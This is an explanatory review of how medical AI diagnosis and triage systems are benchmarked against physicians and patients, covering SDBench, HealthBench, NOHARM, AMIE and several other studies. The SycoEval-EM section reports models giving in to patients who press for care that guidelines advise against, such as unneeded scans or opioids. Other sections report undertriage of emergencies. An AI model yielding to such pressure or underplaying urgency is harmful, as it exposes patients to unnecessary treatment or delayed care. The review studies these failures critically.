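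In the 2026 version, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper configuration reached 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

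Much of the system's success comes from the language model inside it. In the 2025 tests, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases alone and 81.9% inside MAI-DxO. The five roles had a bigger effect on the estimated bill, cutting it from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports the same pattern for the *Science* paper, whose best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

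The published cases could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers set aside the 56 most recent ones until they had finished building the system. Most of these appeared after the training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the others, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

The comparison with doctors is less fair. The 21 physicians in the 2025 tests were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the best of them solved 41% of the cases. A GP would rightly refer patients like these to a specialist. As EconoTimes notes, the 2026 version did not include specialist teams either. The doctors' score also rose by 14 points once they could look things up, so part of the gap in the preprint came from the rule against doing so.

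SDBench differs from a GP's day most in its patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 304 was healthy or had a harmless complaint, and that they therefore could not measure false positives. If two systems both named the right disease in 83% of seriously ill patients, SDBench would give them the same score, even if one wrongly named a serious disease in 1% of the other patients and the second did so in 10%. In a practice where 10 of every 1,000 patients are seriously ill, both systems would find about 8 of them, but the first would raise about 10 false alarms and the second 99. Those taking the test also know that every patient has something worth finding, which a GP cannot assume.

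The Gatekeeper is also easier to question than a patient, because it answers in clinical language from a complete file. If the tired woman's case were in the test, a question about medication would probably bring up the hay fever tablet, because it would be in the notes. The patient who drank sanitiser might have denied it to a less trusted doctor.

### Information released in stages

Arya Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 published cases, giving them each case in stages. The models first received the patient's age, gender and symptoms, and later received examination findings and laboratory results. At each stage the models answered questions, and medical students marked the answers. A model that did badly at one stage still received the information for the next.

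Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model tested failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, although each got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the facts. The first result seems more important for general practice, because a GP often has to act on an early list of possible diagnoses and may never receive the remaining facts.

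How bad it is depends on what counted as failure. The announcement does not define the term, but the study's overall score, PrIME-LLM, offers a clue. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes it as the normalized area of a polygon that represents accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning. Picture five spokes, each as long as the model's accuracy in one area, with their ends joined up. If normalizing means dividing by the largest possible area, then

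score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

where each *a* is an accuracy between 0 and 1. Multiplying neighbours together punishes a model that is strong in one area and weak in the next.

Most likely, any list of differential diagnoses short of full marks counted as a failure. If failing more than 80% of the time instead meant an accuracy below 0.2, even a model that was perfect in the other four areas could score no more than (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 5, or 68%. The best two models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, scored 78%, which would require an accuracy of 0.45 for differentials even if the other four areas were perfect. The models must therefore have earned a good deal of credit for lists that counted as failures.

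A rule like that could produce most of the gap by itself. Suppose the key for a case contains five conditions, and a model includes each of them 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will name all five in only 17% of cases (0.7⁵) and fail the other 83%. The final diagnosis is a single item, so a model that gets it right 90% of the time fails in only 10% of cases. The model that fails 83% of cases would typically leave out one or two of the five conditions, a much smaller fault than its failure rate suggests.

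An all-or-nothing rule treats every omission alike, even though leaving depression off the tired woman's list might do her a lot of harm and leaving off the aftermath of a virus would do her little. The announcement also includes no doctors' scores under the same rule. GPs write short lists under time pressure and might fail just as often.

The models are also no longer new. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out in the summer of 2025, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored lowest at 64%, came out in 2024. Mass General Brigham found that newer models generally did better than older ones.

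### When the key is a vote among doctors

To test whether a system sends patients to the right level of care, researchers usually ask doctors what the right level would have been, because no biopsy or other laboratory test can confirm it.

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) used synthetic cases to test a symptom assistant made by Verily Health, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Verily funded the study and employed its authors. A language model helped write the cases from a handbook of telephone protocols for nurses, varying each patient's background and medical history. Another program then played the patient in a conversation with the assistant, and at the end the assistant recommended immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care.

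Five physicians read the cases and conversations, without seeing the assistant's advice, and chose among the same three levels for each. Some did not finish, but every case had at least three ratings. The most common choice became the correct answer, and ties went to the more urgent level. Of the 772 cases, the panel classified 406 as urgent, 305 as non-urgent and 59 as suitable for self-care. The other two could not be classified.

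The assistant undertriaged 28 of the 406 urgent cases (6.9%). It advised self-care in 56 of the 305 non-urgent cases (18.4%), and recommended more care than the panel did in 40 of the 364 cases that were not urgent (11.0%). The researchers had set limits of 5%, 15% and 30% for these rates in advance, and required the whole uncertainty range to lie below the limit. The assistant met only the third limit, and the company deserves credit for publishing this result about its own product.

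The errors were concentrated in cases on which the physicians themselves were divided. Subtracting the unanimous cases from the totals gives the following.

| Panel's answer | Cases | Unanimous | Undertriaged when unanimous | Undertriaged in other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 406 | 312 (77%) | 3 of 312 (1.0%) | 25 of 94 (27%) |
| Non-urgent | 305 | 92 (30%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 52 of 213 (24%) |
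| Self-care | 59 | 5 (8%) | not possible | not possible |

The assistant undertriaged one in a hundred of the urgent cases on which the physicians were unanimous, and about one in four of the other urgent cases. The second rate is harder to interpret. If three physicians chose immediate care and two chose an appointment, the study counted an assistant that chose an appointment as wrong, even though two of the five physicians agreed with it. Because the patients are fictional, no follow-up can show whether waiting for an appointment would have harmed them.

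The handling of ties had a similar but smaller effect. Thirteen of the urgent cases were urgent only because tied votes went to the higher level, and these cases account for six of the 28 errors. If ties went to the lower level instead, urgent undertriage would fall to 5.6%. Patwardhan also calculated the rates using each reviewer's answers as the key. They ranged from 0% to 16% for urgent undertriage and from 0% to 41% for non-urgent undertriage, so a study that relied on one physician's answers could have reported rates almost anywhere in those ranges.

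The third-to-last column is the most informative for general practice. The physicians agreed on what to do with most emergencies, but with fewer than a third of the patients who needed an appointment and hardly any of those who could stay at home. Most of a GP's patients are in the last two groups. The panel came from emergency and internal medicine, and GPs, who see more harmless illness, might have set the thresholds between levels differently. The researchers set out to write 100 self-care cases, and the panel moved at least 13 of them to a higher level, even assuming that all 28 cases that dropped out of the study were self-care cases.

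The study also gives a rare measure of how much a model's answer sways the people who grade it. For patients it did not send for immediate care, the assistant listed five possible conditions. When physicians wrote their own lists first, at least one condition matched in 76% of comparisons. When the physicians saw the assistant's list and judged whether it contained anything appropriate, a majority said yes in 376 of 377 cases. Part of that difference comes from the matching, which relied on similar spelling and would miss some synonyms. Patwardhan treats the higher figure only as supporting evidence, which seems right.

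ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, did much worse in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who gave it vignettes ranging from sore throats to acute abdominal pain. Ranji reports in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that in more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the correct answer was to seek emergency care at once. It also did not reliably offer crisis resources in a case about a patient contemplating suicide.

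The two undertriage rates, 6.9% and over 50%, don't show that one product is several times safer than the other. Verily's top category covered urgent care as well as emergency departments, so its assistant never had to distinguish patients who should call an ambulance from those who should see a doctor that day. Its cases also included a medical history, with recent diagnoses, laboratory results and a summary of the past year's visits, which Patwardhan concedes many real users would lack. Ranji notes that ChatGPT Health gave more accurate advice when a vignette included vital signs or laboratory results, which someone typing at home seldom has. Written tests are also poor predictors of how the public fares with such systems.

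### A test written for general practice

Few written tests are based on what GPs do. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, GPBench, which was built in China. A committee of ten professors of general medicine and two specialists in medical informatics drew up a list of skills, starting from frameworks such as WONCA's. They gave diagnosis 40% of the weight and treatment decisions 30%. They left out teamwork and leadership because a model has no opportunity to demonstrate them.

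The test has three parts: 3,661 multiple-choice questions, 70 real outpatient records for which the model must write a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and simulated consultations based on the same 70 records. For the records, clinicians wrote reference answers, GPs turned these into scoring criteria, and a separate group of experts checked the result. Experts also marked the responses.

Li and colleagues tested ten models, all since replaced by newer ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the questions, at 82.7%, and on the records, at 81.8 out of 100. The models did much worse at taking a history from simulated patients, who answered only what they were asked, for up to ten rounds. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on this task, at 55.2. With one patient who had abdominal pain, it did not properly ask how bad the pain was, whether it spread or what set it off, and it took an incomplete medication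 history. A similar gap in the medication history would have made it miss the answer in the tired woman's case.

A total score can hide the errors that matter most. Li and colleagues counted how often each model misjudged an acute or critical condition in the 18 records that contained one. DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, misjudged four, more than any other model. Qwen2.5-72B scored nine points lower on the records but misjudged only one. With only 18 cases, this difference could easily be chance.

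The markers also rewarded precision that GPs often can't offer. They faulted models for diagnosing stable angina without grading the patient's heart function, and for recommending less salt without giving a daily limit in grams. In other cases they faulted models for making up grades, such as "acute appendicitis Grade 0". These complaints are reasonable when patients have established disease, as many in the records do. The records come from large hospitals and include cases of severe pancreatitis, advanced kidney failure and scrub typhus, a rare infection. The researchers chose eight chronic diseases and ten symptoms. The symptoms include jaundice, weight loss and blood in the stool, but not tiredness or dizziness.

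GPBench tests a GP's skills mostly on patients who already have a diagnosis. Li and colleagues write that general practice emphasizes working through the possible causes of a symptom over reaching a definitive diagnosis. A test that reflected this would need some records that end with a symptom, such as "tiredness", instead of a diagnosis, and scoring criteria that give full marks for a sensible plan to wait.

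### Scoring free text with HealthBench

A rubric can in principle do that, because it doesn't require a diagnosis. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. A language model helped write most of its 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians contributed to the rubrics. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. Only the positive points count towards the maximum score.

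Suppose the tired woman asks a chatbot whether she should start taking iron. An invented rubric gives 7 points for asking about non-prescription tablets, 6 for advising a blood test before she takes any iron, and 5 for saying which symptoms need prompt attention. It deducts 8 for telling her she has anaemia. The chatbot recommends a blood test, lists the warning signs and asks, "Are you on any medication?"

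A grader has to decide whether that question meets the first criterion. One physician may say it does, since supermarket tablets are medication, and award all 18 points. Another may say it doesn't, because patients often forget such tablets unless someone mentions them, and award 11 points, or 61%. The second physician would be right about this patient, who told her GP that she took nothing.

Real graders face many such decisions. The kappa of roughly 0.36 from Borgohain and Mariathas's HealthBench data is far below the 0.70 and 0.87 for SDBench's judge. The two tasks differ in difficulty, since SDBench's graders compare a short diagnosis with a published one, while HealthBench's must interpret both a rubric sentence and the reply. Rubrics let graders score answers when there is no confirmed diagnosis, but the scores are less repeatable.

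OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to apply the rubrics, and compared its verdicts with those of physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of a possible 1 on macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria physicians consider met and how well it identifies those they consider unmet. It scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes OpenAI uses to group the conversations. This supports using the model in place of one more physician, but where physicians are split, a grader that always sides with the majority will look accurate even if the minority noticed something the majority missed.

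An average over thousands of criteria is more reliable than the verdict on any one of them, provided the grader errs in both directions, so that the errors tend to cancel out. If the grader tends to give credit for half-met criteria, as the weak grader studied by Mahmoud and colleagues did, the errors add up instead.

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. On a subset of 1,000 especially hard conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 46%. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. The scores are useful for comparing models marked by the same grader. A score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the advice was good, because a reply that earns 60% of the points may be missing just minor details or the most important instruction.

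### Counting harmful errors in NOHARM

David Wu and colleagues released the NOHARM benchmark in December 2025. It uses 100 real cases, across ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For these cases, the team collected 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a scan, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. Specialists rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it.

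A model makes an error of commission when it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission when it leaves out an action the patient needed. In the tired woman's case, advising a course of iron without a blood test would be an error of commission, and failing to say when she should come back would be an error of omission. Tests that check only whether a reply contains anything dangerous miss errors of omission, so they favour models that say little.

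Omissions made up 76.6% of the errors across 31 models. The worst models made recommendations with a potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases. The best models scored about ten percentage points higher than generalist physicians on the benchmark's measure of safety when given the same cases. A model's safety score correlated only moderately with its scores on other benchmarks (about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a developer cannot reliably infer one from the other.

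Of the tests described here, NOHARM comes closest to a GP's decisions, because its questions came from primary care and its answer key covers what to do next. But it includes only patients about whom a doctor chose to ask a specialist, and the doctor had already taken the history and decided what to put in the letter. The harm ratings are also specialists' predictions of what would happen if, for example, a patient went without a scan. Specialists may overestimate the danger because the patients they see in their own clinics are the ones for whom waiting did not work.

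## Tests in conversation with actors, simulated patients and the public

The doctors whose letters went into NOHARM had already questioned their patients, so a model taking that test only had to read what the doctors had found out. In a consultation, the doctor or model has to get the facts from someone who may not know which ones matter. Researchers test this skill by having a model talk to trained actors, another language model that plays the patient, or members of the public.

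### AMIE and the trained actors

Medical schools examine students with actors who play patients from a script. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) used this format to compare AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, with 20 primary care doctors in Canada and India. Twenty actors played 159 patients. Each patient consulted AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order, and the actor did not know which was which. Afterwards AMIE and the doctor each ranked three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed tests, treatment and follow-up.

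Every script came with a true diagnosis and a list of other acceptable ones. Three specialists compared both consultations with this answer key and rated them on 32 points, including the history, the diagnoses, the plan and the manner. The actors rated them on 26 points, such as politeness.

AMIE scored significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of the 32 points the specialists rated and on 25 of those the actors rated. It also identified the true diagnosis more often, even when only the first diagnosis on each list counted. When the whole list counted, AMIE had an advantage because it listed ten diagnoses and the doctors about five. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the doctors made up facts, or in whether they gave appropriate advice about seeing the patient in person. Of the 32 points, the one on that advice is the closest to a test of undertriage.

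The researchers then gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations. Its diagnoses from these were about as accurate as its diagnoses from its own consultations, and more accurate than the doctors' diagnoses. So the doctors had gathered the necessary facts as well as AMIE had, but AMIE had drawn better conclusions from them.

That may be because actors make it easy to obtain facts. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* acknowledges that the actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than real patients would. It prints two consultations, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, in which the same actor worked from one script as a 45-year-old woman with chest pain. She told only the doctor that she took a vitamin preparation from the chemist, and only AMIE that she had once had gallstones. Both ranked a heart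 problem first, but AMIE told her to seek care immediately, while the doctor told her to go to an emergency room if the pain came back.

The specialists mostly agreed on whether AMIE had done at least as well as the doctor. They agreed least on how well the two had asked about medication, which is where the tired woman's GP went wrong.

A major advantage of a script over a medical record is that its true diagnosis doesn't depend on whether anybody ordered the right test. But the writer chose that diagnosis, and it may not be the most likely one for the symptoms. Suppose that of 100 real patients who told the actor's story, 70 would have a harmless complaint and 30 the disease in the script. A doctor who put the harmless complaint first would be right about most of those patients but would be marked wrong on the scripted case. An actor also can't recover or come back with a new symptom, so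 the test can't include waiting to see how the illness develops.

Only ten of the 159 scripts mainly described patients with no new diagnosis to worry about. Tu and colleagues call this an important limitation, because most primary care work is ruling out disease. They also left out children and psychiatric patients. The doctors were not used to consulting by text chat, and AMIE's longer replies may have made it seem more attentive.

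AMIE's training used invented patients too. Copies of AMIE played the doctor, the patient and a critic who knew the diagnosis, and the developers discarded conversations in which the doctor missed it. Each round of training produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. Inventing patients avoids the need for confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce in general practice, but every invented patient has a disease and the training rewards the model for finding it. The simulated doctor also had to propose diagnoses and a plan every time, which Tu and colleagues admit may be unrealistic for some conditions.

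Google has since extended these tests. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a version of AMIE that can ask for and interpret images and documents, and that matched or outperformed primary care doctors in consultations with actors. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, actors returned for a second and third visit, at least a day apart, so AMIE had to adjust its plan to new information. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, AMIE did as well as 21 doctors, and sometimes better, across 100 such scenarios. Scripts still determined what happened between visits. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) then tested AMIE with real patients in a primary care clinic.

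### A physician approves the advice afterwards

In most places only a licensed professional may give a patient a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, therefore tested a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but gives no advice specific to the patient. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

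The researchers compared this version with two groups of clinicians under the same restriction, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 scripted cases, each with ten warning signs to ask about. AMIE asked about 64% of these, while the two groups asked about 40% and 52%. An automated grader found that AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had no special training in holding back advice, which doctors find unnatural, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates their ability.

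The supervising physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They needed about 40% less time than doctors in the earlier study spent on a full text consultation. But their edits did not measurably improve the result. Independent physicians judged that the edits made AMIE's diagnoses better in about four of the 60 cases and worse in 13.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the supervisors and the independent physicians may have had different uses for the note in mind. The diagnoses were also mostly right already, so the supervisors had little room to improve them. Supervision matters most for rare and dangerous mistakes, and 60 cases are too few to show whether it catches them.

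A supervisor who only reads the transcript also depends on the questions AMIE asked. In interviews, the supervisors said they wanted more ways to contact the patient themselves.

### Patients played by a language model

Actors are expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the patient from a written case. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, CRAFT-MD. The model under test questions the simulated patient and gives a diagnosis, and another model grades it. Human experts then check the conversations. Harvard Medical School reports that the method processed 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus about 16 hours of experts' time. Doing the same work with people would take an estimated 1,150 hours.

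The researchers tested four models on 2,000 cases covering conditions common in primary care and 12 medical specialties. All four did well on exam-style questions. Their accuracy fell when they had to name a diagnosis without a list of options, and they did worse in conversation than when they received a summary of the conversation. They often failed to ask the right questions. They must also have had trouble piecing together facts that arrived in fragments, because a summary should contain no facts that were missing from the conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery exam questions and also found that accuracy fell in conversation.

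Newer models do much better in a test based on primary care. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) reports on Doctorina, a commercial system that consults patients directly. Clinicians wrote 150 fictional cases in Polish. For each case, the clinician who wrote it and two others had to agree on the main diagnosis, the acceptable alternatives, the tests and the treatment. OpenAI's o3 played the patients, with a list of facts for each case and instructions to answer briefly and truthfully.

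Doctorina's main diagnosis matched the designated one in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for eight physicians. When acceptable alternatives also counted, the figures were 97.3% for Doctorina and 85% for the physicians. Reviewers also rated Doctorina's tests and treatments higher than the physicians'.

Much of Doctorina's success probably came from the language models inside it. The researchers told four general-purpose models only to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient. Kimi K3 matched the designated diagnosis in 78.7% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 74%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66.7%. Doctorina's lead over Kimi K3 was small enough to be due to chance, and Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on tests and treatment.

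The company behind Doctorina ran the study, and several of its authors work for it or helped build the system. This matters because the design left room for judgment:

- Reviewers could see whether an answer came from a doctor or from Doctorina. The records contain only one final rating for each answer, so nobody can calculate how well the reviewers agreed.
- The company had run Doctorina on the cases four times. It excluded two runs because they used a different branch of the software, and based its main result on whichever of the other two had fewer technical failures.
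- The original plan had two main outcomes, including top-3 accuracy. The researchers settled on the final main outcome later, because the reviewers had not recorded what top-3 accuracy required.

The choice of run cannot explain all of Doctorina's lead over the physicians, since Doctorina also led by 23.7 points in the other eligible run. The physicians' working conditions are a more serious concern. Each had about six hours for 30 cases, or 12 minutes per case, and had to type their questions and work without reference books or websites. Three of the eight were still in training.

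Doctorina's results also varied between the two eligible runs. In 22 of the 150 cases, it matched the designated diagnosis in one run but not in the other.

The cases favoured definite answers because the researchers selected common diagnoses from Polish health service data but left out codes that name only a symptom. GPs often use such codes, but in this test a doctor who concluded "tiredness, cause unclear" could never be marked correct. Like SDBench's Gatekeeper, the simulated patients answered from a complete list of facts, which real patients don't have.

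The most useful result for general practice is that a correct diagnosis correlated only weakly with the rating of the plan across the physicians and the five AI systems, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.27 for tests and 0.09 to 0.29 for treatment. Reviewers rated the tests or treatment below "good" in 23 of the 123 cases that Doctorina diagnosed correctly. They rated both the tests and the treatment good or excellent in 14 of the 27 cases it diagnosed incorrectly.

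These correlations may somewhat understate the link between a correct diagnosis and a good plan. Most of the better systems' plans received top marks, which leaves little variation for a correct diagnosis to explain, and a single reviewer's marks depend a good deal on chance. But a weak link also makes medical sense. Two illnesses with similar symptoms often call for the same blood tests and the same advice about when to come back, so a doctor can choose the wrong one and still look after the patient well. A doctor can also name the right illness and prescribe the wrong drug, so diagnostic accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the plan.

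In eight cases, none of the five AI systems gave the designated diagnosis, and in seven of those no physician did either. Nkansah and colleagues suggest checking these cases for ambiguous reference answers as well as shared mistakes. Three clinicians had agreed on each answer, but they had written or read the whole case, while the physicians and AI systems had to ask for the details piece by piece.

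### Patients who insist on the wrong treatment

Doctors agree much more closely when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model play emergency patients who demanded care that guidelines advise against: opioids for a new backache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a brain scan for a migraine. The patients kept pressing for ten exchanges, whatever the answer. The models playing the doctor had the relevant guideline in their instructions.

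Across 1,425 conversations with 19 models from 2025 and earlier, two models never gave in to patients' requests and one always did. How often models gave in depended on what the patients asked for, but tactics such as expressing fear or citing a study made little difference. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics, but it ordered a scan in 52% of the conversations about headache.

Two physicians separately judged 95 of the conversations, and their kappa on whether the model had given in was 0.94, which implies that they disagreed about only three or so. Agreement on missed diagnoses in English practices and on HealthBench's criteria was far lower. The physicians in Peng and colleagues' study only had to judge whether the model had agreed to the request, which the transcript showed. They did not have to diagnose the patient or predict what would happen.

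Agreement fell when the question needed more interpretation. One physician thought the model had avoided the issue in five of the 95 conversations, and the other thought so in ten. A panel of three language models graded all the conversations and found no avoidance. Vedadi and colleagues found similar disagreement over a seemingly simple rule, that AMIE must not give personal medical advice. Three raters checked 1,309 of the earlier AMIE's messages against this rule and agreed on only 80%.

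A test can also be incomplete even when agreement is high. Every patient in SycoEval-EM asked for something unnecessary, so a model that refused every request would have had a perfect score for not giving in. To show that a model refuses for the right reasons, the test would also need patients with headaches who do need a scan.

### Members of the public

Unlike actors and simulated patients, who answer a doctor's questions, people who use a chatbot at home have to start the conversation, decide what to mention, and decide what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

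Each participant read about a medical problem as if it were their own, then said which health service they needed and which conditions had led them to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two of the ten scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

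Seven doctors, five of them GPs, produced the answer key. Three wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right disposition for each, chosen from a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. The other four read the finished scenarios without seeing those answers and listed the conditions they would consider. A condition counted as relevant if it appeared on any of the four lists.

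The answer key for disposition is unusually firm, but only because the doctors rewrote any scenario on which they disagreed. The physicians who judged Verily's cases often disagreed about patients who were not emergencies, and a GP cannot change a real patient's case to resolve such disagreement. The answer key for conditions is lenient. For a student with a sudden, severe headache, it included both bleeding around the brain and cluster headache, which is painful but not life-threatening. The researchers therefore also scored a separate list of dangerous conditions.

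When the models received the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did no worse at choosing a disposition and clearly better at identifying conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate between 45% and 48%. It was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions. Participants were randomly assigned, so these results are probably due to using the models rather than to differences between the participants.

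All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Those who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, so a developer who relied on user satisfaction would have missed these errors.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model replied and how much afterwards.

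| Group | Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions in participants' answers (average, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so about 69% of the time, and fewer than 35% of participants included a relevant condition in their answers. The second drop was therefore at least as large as the first. Command R+ did worst with the full scenarios and mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users' answers contained the fewest relevant conditions.

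Part of the early loss came from people's incomplete messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

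Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, but the other symptoms were alarming enough to warrant asking the first participant about it.

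The later loss came from users having to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than chance. Some judged the suggestions by tone, including one who said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

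The drop from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates the effect of conversation. An answer scored if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had a better chance. A model given the full scenario and asked for all relevant conditions can easily write a long list. This doesn't affect the table's last column in the same way, because that column compares groups of people who answered the same question.

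Even when given all the facts, the models chose the wrong disposition, or level of care, in 44% of cases. So better conversation alone could not have raised users' scores on disposition much above 56%, unless users had learned when to ignore the advice.

### Why exam questions and simulated users did not predict this

Developers often cite exam scores as evidence that a model is ready for medical use. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave the right answer. A model's exam score for a scenario gave almost no indication of how well its users would do on it. An exam question contains the relevant facts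 and usually lists the right answer among the options, so it doesn't test either of the steps where information was lost.

Simulated users did much better than the human participants when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the participants' place. Over 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%.

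The simulated users were also much more uniform than real people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people varied because they left out different facts, asked different questions and trusted the answers to different degrees.

A simulation whose scores are too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard. Ideally, if simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users would also score about ten points higher. Real users scored only two to three points higher for disposition, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the most favourable are well short of ten points.

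This also weakens tests like CRAFT-MD and the Doctorina study, but less, because in those tests the model leads the conversation and the patient only has to answer, which gives the patient fewer chances to make mistakes. Training with simulated patients has the same weakness. Baichuan-M2 was trained this way, and a model that learns to question a simulated patient may not learn what to do with someone who writes one vague sentence and then stops replying.

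### What newer models might change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models were out of date by the time the study appeared. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people who use them will do better.

Improvement is most likely in the first half of the conversation. The four general-purpose models in the Doctorina study had to ask for nearly all the information, and they still reached the designated diagnosis in 67% to 79% of cases. A model that questions users in the same way should recover some of the facts that people leave out of their opening message. The loss later in the conversation depends more on how the model presents its conclusions. Stating clearly which possibility matters most, and what to do about it today, would leave users with less to choose from, but this would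 help only if the model's advice on disposition was better than that of the 2024 models.

The participants were also not ill. Each received £2.25, and some may have put in less effort than they would for their own chest pain. People with real symptoms would have more reason to read the replies carefully, but they might also be frightened or in pain. Unlike patients, the participants had every fact they needed on the page. Someone playing the tired woman would have just read about the hay fever tablet and would only have had to decide whether to mention it.

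## Observation of AI in real clinics and after release

Patients in a clinic don't have a written list of symptoms to consult, and some turn out to want help with something other than the problem they booked for. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested AMIE with such patients between April and November 2025 in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The practice has about 40,000 patients.

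Each patient had an urgent care appointment, a prompt visit for a single problem. The patient consulted AMIE by text chat up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history, summarised it so that the patient could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any mistakes. The researchers then sent the transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses to the doctor who would see the patient. AMIE also drafted a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw.

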